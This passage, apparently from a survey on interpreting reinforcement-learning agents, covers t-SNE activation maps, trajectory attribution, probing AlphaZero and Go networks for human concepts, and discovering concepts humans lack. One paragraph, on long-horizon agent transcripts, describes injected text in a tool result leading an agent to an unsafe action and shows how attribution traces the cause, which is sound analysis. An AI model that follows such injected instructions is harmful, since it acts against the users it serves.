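2. Let it play, and record 120,000 states along with the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in each. Also record the Q-values, the action, the reward, and facts about the game such as the player's position and remaining lives.
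3. Reduce the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
4. Place each state on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), so that states with similar activations end up close together.
5. Colour the points by value, action or game facts, click on points to see the screens, and look for clusters with a common meaning.

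To place the points, t-SNE first turns the distances between activations into a probability $p_{ij}$ for each pair of states $i$ and $j$, which is high for close neighbours. For positions $y_i$ and $y_j$ on the map, it defines a matching probability and adjusts the positions to minimise the KL divergence between the two distributions:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}\qquad \text{KL}=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

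A pair with a high $p_{ij}$ and a low $q_{ij}$ adds a lot to the sum, so close neighbours tend to stay together. Pairs with a low $p_{ij}$ add little wherever they sit on the map, so the distance between two clusters may mean nothing.

Zahavy and colleagues also drew arrows from each state to the next. If the agent entered a cluster at one end and left at the other, they interpreted the cluster as a skill, a stretch of behaviour with a clear start and finish. They concluded that the network organises states in a hierarchy that nobody had designed.

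They then automated part of this work with a version of k-means clustering that assigns each state to a group together with its neighbours in time. They used the groups to build a small model of the agent's behaviour, with each group as a state and each transition between groups as a skill. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) describes a similar automatic method that gave clear interpretations in two Atari games, but the paper is presented as work in progress and has no quantitative results.

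These maps work the same way for any number of actions, because t-SNE uses only the network's activations. But a person has to name the clusters and may read too much into them, as with saliency maps. A cluster shows that the activations are similar in certain states, but not that the agent uses whatever those states have in common.

### Tracing a decision to training data

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, look for the training trajectories that led to a decision. Their method is mainly for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories:

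1. A network that reads sequences turns each trajectory into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar vectors.
3. The investigator trains one policy on all the data and, for each cluster, another policy on everything except that cluster.
4. The method compares the actions these policies choose in the state in question, and attributes the decision to the cluster whose removal changes the action most.

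Suppose an agent trained on recorded chess games plays 3...Nf6 with probability 0.60. If training it without the games in which Black castled early lowers the probability to 0.58, and training it without the games in which Black attacked the pawn on e4 lowers it to 0.25, the method attributes the move to the second group of games.

People find it hard to make such attributions themselves. In a simple navigation task, Deshmukh and colleagues found that participants misidentified the influences on a decision 30% of the time on average and missed important trajectories. This seems to conflict with the reproducibility study *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues, 2024), which lists among the original paper's main claims that people correctly identify the trajectories.

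Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, apply the idea to agents with several goals, such as a simulated robot that should run fast but save energy. They cut trajectories into pieces of 20 steps, cluster the pieces, and measure how each goal's reward changes when they retrain without one cluster. If all the rewards fall, the new policy may just have had worse data, so they look for clusters whose removal raises one reward and lowers another. This pattern suggests that the behaviour in the removed cluster was part of a trade-off.

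In *TREX*, Rajapakse and colleagues train a smaller policy to imitate the original agent from at most 12,500 steps of play for each setting of the goals. They then retrain the imitator, not the original agent, so the results describe the original agent only to the extent that the imitator learned the same behaviour for the same reasons.

Self-play makes the method much harder to apply because the training data depend on the agent. Removing a group of AlphaZero's early games would change the network, and so change every game it played afterwards. The difference in the final policy would then reflect both the missing games and all the later changes. Each cluster would also require another full training run. An investigator could use an imitator here too, but it would have learned from finished games rather than from self-play.

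### Finding the steps that decided the outcome

Trajectory analysis can also try to identify which steps decided the result. EDGE (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate model to predict an episode's final reward from its states and actions. The model gives each time step a weight, and EDGE treats the steps with the largest weights as critical. But a step can have a large weight because it shows who is winning, even if the agent's action there made no difference.

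StateMask, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the steps most critical to an agent's total reward by randomizing its actions. It trains a second network that decides at each step whether to let the agent act or replace its action with a random one. Training rewards this network for replacing as many actions as possible while keeping the expected total reward close to the original. The critical steps are those where the network still lets the agent act.

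Replacing the agent's action with a random one, as StateMask does, works well if a random action is usually harmless, as it often is for a fraction of a second in an Atari game. In chess, a random legal move is usually bad. If the thirty moves in the opening position above have an average value of −0.25, a random move is on average 0.30 worse than the best move, while the second-best move is only 0.02 worse. StateMask could then mark most of the game as critical, much as the gap between the best and worst moves would. Replacing the agent's move with its second choice would be a better test for chess.

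Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank whole trajectories. They multiply the gap between the best and worst Q-values by a second factor and average the result over all the steps of a trajectory $\tau$:

$$I_\tau=\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\Delta Q(s)\,R(s,a)$$

They tried several versions of the factor $R$. The best was $|V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$, which is meant to measure how close the agent is to its goal.

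They tested the ranking on trajectories from all stages of training. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five top-ranked trajectories had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. When ranked by the gap alone, the top five averaged 117 and ran to the time limit of 1,000 steps. This is weak evidence that the formula measures importance, because simply sorting by reward would find the trajectories with the highest reward.

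Clifford F and colleagues then took the best of the top-ranked trajectories and, at each state along it, forced the agent to take a different action before returning to its policy. All the alternatives earned less reward. This result is less impressive because they had chosen the trajectory for its good outcome. They also concede that the ranking offers less insight into a fully trained agent, because nearly all its trajectories are of similar quality.

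The formula would make the problem worse in chess. If a position's value is that of its best move and the final value is 1, the easy endgame in the table scores 1.38 × 0.98 ≈ 1.35 and the opening scores 0.05. The position with only one good move scores zero because its value is zero.

### Transcripts of language-model agents

For a language model trained by reinforcement learning, each action can be a single token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of many thousands. The gap between the two best tokens may only reflect a choice between synonyms, so it makes more sense to analyse larger units. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) divides the transcript of a tool-using agent into components, counting each tool call and its result as one. It then scores every earlier component by how much it contributed to a chosen action, so an investigator can see where to look first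 in a long transcript. In one example, the agent takes an unsafe action in the fourth component. According to the reference answer, the main cause is the second component, a tool result containing injected text, and the third also contributed. To compare many transcripts, an investigator can turn them into vectors and cluster them, as with game trajectories. A ranking that matches the reference answer is not necessarily faithful. A more direct test would be to remove the injected text, run the agent again and check whether it still takes the unsafe action.

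### States the agent never visited

All of these methods start from recorded play, so they can't show what the agent does in states it never visited. More recordings from the same source don't solve this. If 3,000 independent self-play games contain no serious blunder, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one game in a thousand contains one. But this estimate applies only to games that start in the same way and are played against the same kind of opponent.

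In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) try to widen the range of states people see by guiding the agent into unfamiliar ones and showing what it does there. In their user study, this worked better than the baseline methods on one of two tasks in which people judged agents. But someone still has to decide where to guide the agent, and in a two-player game an opponent can deliberately lead it into positions that never came up in self-play.

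## Human concepts in networks trained by self-play

Recorded games show an agent's moves but not how its network computes them, so researchers can use a *probe*, a small model that tries to predict a human concept, such as king safety, from the activations of one layer. AlphaZero's training included no human games, so if its network encodes king safety, it developed the concept through self-play. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept to choose moves, which is harder to establish.

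### What a probe measures

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function $c$ that assigns a number to each input $z^0$ of the network. A simple one detects the bishop pair:

$$c(z^0)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the player to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Other concepts take many values. Stockfish's mobility score, for example, depends on how many squares each side's pieces attack.

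A linear probe multiplies each activation in layer $l$ by a weight and adds up the results:

$$g(z^l)=w^\top z^l+b$$

For yes-or-no concepts, a logistic function then turns the sum into a probability. Training leaves the network alone and adjusts only $w$ and $b$, to minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(g(z^l_n)-c(z^0_n)\right)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

over $N$ positions. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero and makes the probe *sparse*. AlphaZero has 16,384 activations after each of its 20 blocks (256 for each square of the board), so a probe that was free to use them all could fit accidents of its training sample.

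McGrath and colleagues score the probe on positions it didn't see in training. For concepts with many values, they use $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. An $r^2$ of 0.75 means the mean squared error is a quarter of what guessing the average would give. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescale accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

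### Why a deeper layer can help

Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so a layer can make information about the position easier to read but cannot add information that the input lacks.

Suppose White has a rook on d1 or e1, Black has a queen on d8 or e8, and the squares between them are empty. The rook can take the queen if they are on the same file. A linear probe on the raw board gives each piece on each square a fixed weight, so to detect the capture it needs

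$$w_{Rd1}+w_{Qd8}>t,\quad w_{Re1}+w_{Qe8}>t,\quad w_{Rd1}+w_{Qe8}<t,\quad w_{Re1}+w_{Qd8}<t$$

for some threshold $t$. This is impossible. The first two sums add up to the same total as the last two, and that total can't be both above and below $2t$. If some layer has an activation that is high whenever a rook attacks the queen, however, the probe needs only one weight.

When a probe scores higher on a deeper layer than on the input, the network has made the concept more accessible to a linear model. McGrath and colleagues connect this accessibility to a formal measure of the information available to an observer with limited computing power.

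### Probing AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine that evaluates positions with handwritten formulas, and wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a knight attacks two pieces of higher value at once. They sampled positions from 100,000 human games, trained each probe on about 100,000 positions, or at least 50,363 for rare yes-or-no concepts, and tested it on another 30,000.

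McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept, at every block, and at many points in the million training steps of an AlphaZero run. They plot the scores for each concept against depth in the network and training time, and call this a what-when-where plot. The test positions are the same throughout, so any change in the score must come from the network.

The plots include two controls. Probes on the input show how much a linear model can predict from the board alone, and probes on the untrained network show how much comes from randomly mixing the inputs. A third control replaces the concept with random numbers, and those probes scored zero everywhere. This control is the weakest because no probe could predict random numbers for new positions, even one capable of computing the real concept itself.

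| Concept | How well the probes did |
|---|---|
| Each side's total material | High everywhere, including on the input |
| Stockfish's total score | $r^2$ above 0.75 after 10 blocks, from 64,000 training steps on |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Rises throughout the trained network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and for imbalance between piece types | Peak in an early block, then drop sharply |
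| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as one's own bishop | Low even at their best |

Many scores began to rise at around 32,000 training steps. In the trained network, they typically rose over the early blocks and levelled off after about block 10, so the later blocks may mostly select moves or compute things that aren't on the list.

When a concept's score drops in later blocks, the network has either discarded the information or encoded it in a form a linear probe can't read. Looking only at the last layer, as Zahavy and colleagues did with their maps of Atari agents, could miss these concepts.

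### When a low score is the probe's fault

The difference in material between the two sides is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear probe with no penalty on its weights could compute it perfectly from the board. Yet the sparse probes could predict it only after the network was trained, and they did better in deeper layers. They could predict each side's total material from the input, probably because both totals shrink as a game goes on and a rough estimate is good enough. The difference is usually small, so predicting it requires an exact count, which uses more weights than the penalty allows. The higher score in deeper layers may therefore mean only that the network has gathered a simple sum into a few activations.

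Concepts that can apply anywhere on the board have a similar problem. Suppose a network has one activation per square, which is high when the opponent's queen is on that square and can be captured. Together, these activations contain all the information, but a sparse probe might use only the squares where queens are most often captured and miss captures elsewhere. Pawn concepts make up a disproportionate share of the low scores, and McGrath and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty affects them more because there are more pawns than any other kind of piece.

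McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where it favoured White too much, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search plays out exchanges before applying the formula, but AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate positions where exchanges haven't been played out. The probe predicted Stockfish's score from activations that also reflect the possible capture, so it found a concept related to Stockfish's but not the same.

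### The order in which concepts come to predict the value

To relate the concepts to AlphaZero's judgement, McGrath and colleagues predicted the output of its value head from the concepts alone:

$$\hat v=\tanh\left(w^\top c(z^0)+b\right)$$

Here $c(z^0)$ is a list of concept values, and the tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. New weights were fitted at each stage of training. When the list included only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights had settled close to the conventional piece values after 128,000 steps.

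Of six broader Stockfish concepts used to predict the value, material became predictive first, at 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps, around when probes began to detect many concepts in the activations. Space (the number of safe squares in the centre) became predictive late and had a low weight, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, reached a similar view before he saw these results. He received 100 games from each of three matches between versions of AlphaZero at different stages of training. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it evaluated material better. In his view, the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety, and by 128,000 the program was better at predicting which attacks would succeed.

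Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had each pair of versions play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from positional ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 points in the tactical openings and 123 in the positional ones. If the games are independent, the first difference could easily be due to chance, but the second probably isn't. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

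The weights describe correlations between Stockfish's concepts and AlphaZero's value. A player with mobile pieces tends to be winning for other reasons too, so a large weight for mobility doesn't show that the network computes mobility and adds it to the value.

### Openings

AlphaZero's openings changed quickly during the same period. An untrained network gives the four most popular replies to 1. e4 (c5, c6, e5 and e6) a combined probability of about 20%, since they are four of Black's twenty legal moves. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, their combined probability rose to 80%.

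Human play developed in the opposite direction, from a narrow choice of first moves to a wider one. McGrath and colleagues measure the spread with entropy, where $H$ bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among $2^H$ moves.

| Whose first move | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76 to 3.02 | 7 to 8 |
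| Human games, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

The trends clearly differ in direction, but their levels are less comparable. The earliest human figure comes from only 135 games. AlphaZero's self-play adds random noise to the move probabilities and draws the early moves at random, so the trained network keeps some probability on every first move.

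McGrath and colleagues also looked at the position after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, in which AlphaZero played 3...Nf6 against Stockfish. They trained the program four times from different random parameters and recorded the network's probabilities for Black's reply:

| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

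Probing a second training run showed the concepts developing in nearly the same way as in the first, so the concept scores seem unlikely to explain why one network prefers 3...Nf6 and another 3...a6. Both moves are sound, so the preference may come from chance differences in training.

### Factors found without a list of concepts

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* avoids this by looking for recurring patterns in the activations themselves. McGrath and colleagues arranged each block's activations in a matrix $\hat Z$, with a row for each square and a column for each of the 256 channels, and approximated it as

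$$\hat Z\approx\Omega F,\qquad \Omega\ge0,\quad F\ge0$$

The matrix $F$ holds 36 patterns of channels, called factors, and $\Omega$ holds the weight of each factor on each square. Because the weights belong to squares, an investigator can display a factor as shading on the board and try to interpret it.

Some factors showed possible moves. One factor in the first block marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and longer moves appeared only in later blocks. This fits the architecture, in which each step of computation combines a square only with its neighbours. A factor in the third block seemed to count the enemy pieces that could move to each square.

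Of the 720 factors, most of those in later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues caution that even the plausible interpretations need a quantitative test. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* instead looks for concepts that human players don't have.

### Words from Go commentary

Go has no equivalent of Stockfish's handwritten list of concepts. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) instead uses comments that volunteers wrote on 9,524 games. Its probes take a network's activations for a position and predict whether the comment on that position contains a given Go term. The study covers 30 such terms, with 60 ordinary words as controls.

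They also compared a network trained to imitate moves from 228,000 games with ELF OpenGo, an open-source program trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | the opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
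| Ko | a repeating sequence of captures | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | a row of adjacent stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | a threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Territory | empty space that a player controls | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than control words ($p=1.8\times10^{-5}$), and the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. This suggests that a network doesn't need to copy human moves to develop activations related to these terms. But some terms may be predictable for simple reasons. For example, "fuseki" means the opening, which a probe could recognise from the small number of stones. The control word "opponents" also scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms.

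ELF OpenGo's small advantage on concepts such as "ko" and "atari" isn't clear evidence about self-play either, because ELF OpenGo is also a stronger player than the imitation network and receives different information about the board. Its input includes earlier positions, while the imitation network's input includes the number of liberties.

Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules to detect walls, cuts, eyes and ladders directly on the board. The average scores for these four patterns were 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms in comments. Much of this gap arises because commentators often don't mention an obvious wall. Probes detected the patterns best in early layers and the terms best in later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers encode more abstract ideas. It could also be that people comment on good and bad moves, and the later layers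 are closer to the network's choice of move.

### Why readable does not mean used

These results all concern what a probe can read from a network. The network might not use the concept that the probe predicts, for several reasons.

A probe may compute part of a concept itself instead of reading it from the network. For example, a powerful probe could compute the bishop pair from any layer that preserves the positions of the pieces. McGrath and colleagues chose sparse linear probes to limit this problem, but these probes miss concepts that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

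Concepts are also correlated with each other. McGrath and colleagues measured how each activation in AlphaZero's first layer varies with the pieces on the board. One activation responds to a pattern around the centre, but it is also correlated with rooks on a1 and a8, because the pattern occurs almost only in openings, when the rooks are still in their corners. A probe for "rook on a1" could use this activation even though the activation depends only on the centre.

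Changing a chess position doesn't always separate two concepts. If a queen shields its king from an enemy rook, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so the experimenter changes both whether the queen can be captured and whether the king is in check.

The results also depend on the dataset. Half of the test positions for a yes-or-no concept contain it, but many concepts are rare in real games. Suppose a certain kind of fork occurs in 1% of positions in those games, and a probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the fork is there. Then 0.9% of positions would be correct detections and 9.9% would be false alarms. If a commentator used this probe to explain AlphaZero's moves, only one in twelve of the forks it detected would be real.

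### Testing whether the agent can use a concept

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of behaviour to study an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex on a 9 × 9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and White tries to connect the left edge to the right. Pieces never move or leave the board, and a draw is impossible.

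Hex players have names for many useful patterns. In a *bridge*, two pieces of the same colour are separated by two empty cells, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. Lovering and colleagues tested seven patterns that help a player connect pieces and two kinds of cell that are pointless to fill, including the *dead cell*, which can't affect the result whoever fills it.

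For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and trained linear probes on each of the network's eight layers. As a stricter control than random targets, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way and trained new probes on the network's activations for these boards. Scrambled boards contain the same information, but the pieces no longer form shapes that mean anything in Hex. The difference in accuracy between real and scrambled boards is the probe's *selectivity*. If a probe is right 95% of the time on real boards and 70% on scrambled ones, only the extra 25 points can reflect the network's knowledge of the game.

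The probes had high selectivity for most concepts, but low selectivity for two patterns called ladders. Lovering and colleagues suspect that ladders are easy to detect in any encoding because they run along the edge and have few possible arrangements. Probes did best in the final layers when a pattern was connected to the edges, so that using it would win the game, and in the middle layers when the same pattern stood alone in the middle of the board.

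The behavioural tests use 100 boards per concept. For the bridge, the procedure is:

1. Place a bridge on the board and connect it to Black's two edges.
2. Connect White's pieces to White's edges, so that White wins if Black fails to complete the bridge.
3. Add random pieces to make the position legal.
4. Have White fill one of the two empty cells, and check whether the agent fills the other.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connecting patterns to win. In 25% of the tests on pointless cells, it still made at least one useless move. It may have recognised these cells anyway. Its training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so a wasted move in a won position carries no penalty. In one such position, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

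The agent with search began to pass the tests before the policy network alone did, and test results improved before probe results. An agent with search can complete a bridge by trying moves and seeing which ones lose, so passing a test doesn't show that the network encodes bridges. The policy network's results are better evidence because it chooses moves without searching.

The probes and tests show that the network contains readable information about the bridge and that the agent can play it correctly, but not that the information causes the correct play. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they didn't check whether the agent misplays the boards on which the probe fails to detect the pattern. They add that the agent could pass all the tests for connecting patterns by following a general rule of interrupting any chain that is about to win.

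### Removing a concept from the training data

Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network instead of handwritten formulas. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed this network and compared its evaluations with those of the formulas. They found that the network places more emphasis on dynamic features of a position and judges king safety differently.

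Pálsson and Björnsson then tested concept probing itself in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*. They measured how much each concept matters to playing strength and compared this with the accuracy of the probes. For example, to measure the importance of having the only bishop pair, they removed every position with that feature from the training data, trained a new network, and had it play. They took the loss in playing strength as the concept's importance. One concept, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, was meant to be useless.

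They concluded that a linear probe's accuracy is a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance. They recommended using more complex probes and also probing networks that never saw the concept in training. If a probe still finds the concept there, its accuracy on the normal network is only weak evidence that the network learned the concept because it was useful. Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta* (2024), describes probe accuracy and concept importance as only moderately correlated.

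Removing positions also removes whatever else the network could have learned from them. For example, positions in which only one side has a queen are an important part of learning to win. Playing strength also measures whether a concept is useful rather than whether the network uses it, and a network could rely on a concept that doesn't improve its results.

### Concepts in the choice of moves

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) relates concepts to moves instead of activations. It obtains a probability $p_l(a|s)$ for each move at each layer $l$ of a chess network, and calculates how much a Stockfish 8 concept would change on average if the layer chose the move:

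$$\Delta_l=\sum_a p_l(a|s)\left[c(s_a)-c(s)\right]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3...Nf6 raises Black's mobility by 0.4 and 3...a6 raises it by 0.1. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a score of 0.31, and one that gives them 0.4 and 0.6 has a score of 0.22. The first layer favours moves that increase mobility more strongly.

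This measure doesn't depend on a probe, and it is based on the choice of move. But a move has many effects at once, so a layer that favours developing knights will score high for mobility even if nothing in the network represents mobility.

A more direct test would be to change the activations that a probe reads and see whether the network's move changes. McGrath and colleagues suggest this but warn that the changed activations may be unlike any that occur in play, so the later layers could produce nonsense. Researchers have since made such changes in Leela Chess Zero, which they also probed for future moves.

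## Concepts that human players do not have

Probes need labelled examples, so probing AlphaZero for Stockfish's concepts won't reveal anything that AlphaZero learned by self-play and human players have no word for. A move in Go hints that such knowledge exists. The 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol seemed to violate long traditions of play, and AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

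Falling probe scores are a more ambiguous sign of concepts that people don't have. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a chess network with 270 million parameters for human concepts such as control of the centre. Accuracy reached 85% in early layers but fell to 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may encode concepts unfamiliar to people, but, as with AlphaZero's falling scores, they may instead encode familiar ones in a form the probes can't read.

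*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for extracting unnamed concepts from AlphaZero and an attempt to teach them to grandmasters. The numbers below come from the 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Dictionary learning, which finds sparse features, is another way to look for unnamed concepts.

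### A unit of knowledge

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means the concept is useful for some task, and "unit" means it is minimal, with nothing irrelevant in it. They test for concepts by transfer. If one agent has a concept, it should be possible to teach it to another agent, which then does better on problems it hasn't seen.

A *static* concept, like the bishop pair, is present in a single position. A *dynamic* concept, like a plan to move the pieces from one side of the board to the other, appears only over a sequence of positions. The method looks for new dynamic concepts and uses human-labeled static concepts only to check that it works.

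The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations of one layer, so, like a linear probe, it can miss concepts that the network represents in other ways.

### From a plan to a vector

In one position from the study, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king on f8. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5. AlphaZero plays Qc1 to start regrouping White's pieces on the queenside, away from the king. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

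To find the concept behind such a plan, they take two lines from AlphaZero's search tree, the line that the search prefers and one with a clearly lower value or visit count. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations of the chosen layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of the inferior one. The concept vector $v$ is the solution of

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^+\ \ge\ v^\top z_t^-\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

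where $T$ is the length of the line. The L1 norm $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the same penalty that made the probes sparse, and here it is how the method makes a concept minimal. Each concept gets its own problem of this kind. The problems are convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

Suppose that the preferred line starts with Qc1 and the inferior line with Rxh5, and that the layer has only three activations. After one move they are (3, 1, 2) in the Qc1 line and (1, 1, 3) in the Rxh5 line. The difference is (2, 0, −1), so the constraint for $t=1$ is

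$$2v_1-v_3\ge0$$

After two moves the activations are (4, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), which gives $2v_1+v_2\ge0$. Each constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the Qc1 line as in the Rxh5 line at the same depth.

The zero vector solves the problem as written, because it satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible norm. Getting a useful solution requires another condition, such as a minimum gap between the two sides. With a gap of 1, the solution to the example is $v=(0.5, 0, 0)$. It uses only the first activation, which is the only one that is higher in the Qc1 line at both steps.

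AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as the loss of a piece. Schut and colleagues call this prophylactic planning, and they reverse the inequality to find such concepts. They discard pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

They also add $T-5$ inferior lines that branch off after one or more moves of the preferred line, so a preferred line of ten moves gives at most 50 constraints. With so few constraints on a layer's 16,384 activations, some vector will nearly always fit, even if the plan contains no idea worth naming. Finding a vector is therefore no evidence of a concept, and the method depends on the steps that follow.

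### Where to look

Schut and colleagues selected positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. A 75-point gap means the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one, so both were strong. The difference in their choices probably comes from something AlphaZero learned late in training.

To choose layers, they fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. They then computed the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary.

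| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Last of the twenty blocks | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Policy layer | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In the two layers that Schut and colleagues search for concepts, the rank of the activations is higher for AlphaZero's games than for human games, by about 5% in the last block and 3% in the policy layer. They interpret the extra directions as a sign of concepts that don't occur in human games. They point out that the inputs can't explain the difference, since their rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games.

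Alternatively, the network may simply distinguish more finely between positions like those it trained on, since it trained on AlphaZero's games and never on human ones.

### Can another network learn it?

The method produces many vectors, and most of them are of no use. Some represent known concepts, and others apply to only one position. The first filter keeps a vector only if a weaker network can learn from it:

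1. Find *prototypes* of the concept, which are other positions where the same vector satisfies the constraints for AlphaZero's preferred line and an inferior one.
2. Choose a student from the versions of AlphaZero saved during training. It is the latest version that picks the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. Train the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
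4. Measure how often the student picks the final network's move on the remaining prototypes.

A weak student will learn something from almost any position that a stronger teacher has labelled, so Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they performed as well on the concept's test positions as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

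The students that trained on prototypes also improved more on *random* positions than the students that trained on random positions. This suggests that the prototypes are good teaching material in general, perhaps because they come from positions where strong networks disagree. The result makes it harder to argue that the students learned one specific concept.

The published training curves are for a student saved after 16,000 steps. In the run that McGrath and colleagues studied, material had only just begun to predict AlphaZero's value estimates at that stage. A grandmaster may already know a concept that helps such a weak player.

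This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the 20% limit in the second step, so many of the rejected vectors may describe moves that early versions of AlphaZero already found, rather than ideas that cannot be taught.

### Is it absent from human games?

The second filter is for novelty. Singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which a set of activations varies, in order of importance. Schut and colleagues apply it to the activations from human games, which gives directions $h_1, h_2, \dots$, and to those from AlphaZero's games, which gives $a_1, a_2, \dots$. They then check how well the first $k$ directions of each set can reconstruct the concept vector:

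$$\text{novelty}_k(v)=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i h_i\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i a_i\Big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error with the human directions, and the second is the error with AlphaZero's. Suppose $v=(0.6, 0.8)$, the main human direction is $(1, 0)$ and AlphaZero's is $(0, 1)$. With $k=1$, the human direction can reproduce only the first component, 0.6, which leaves an error of $0.8^2=0.64$. AlphaZero's direction leaves an error of $0.6^2=0.36$, so the novelty is $0.64-0.36=0.28$.

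A vector passes the second filter if the score is positive for every $k$ tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 pass the first filter and 17 or 18 pass both.

An idea can pass the novelty test even if humans already know it. Schut and colleagues fitted the vectors to positions from AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's directions may reconstruct them better even when the idea is familiar. Because the test compares games, it may also count an idea as new when grandmasters know it well but rarely get the chance to use it.

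### The study with four grandmasters

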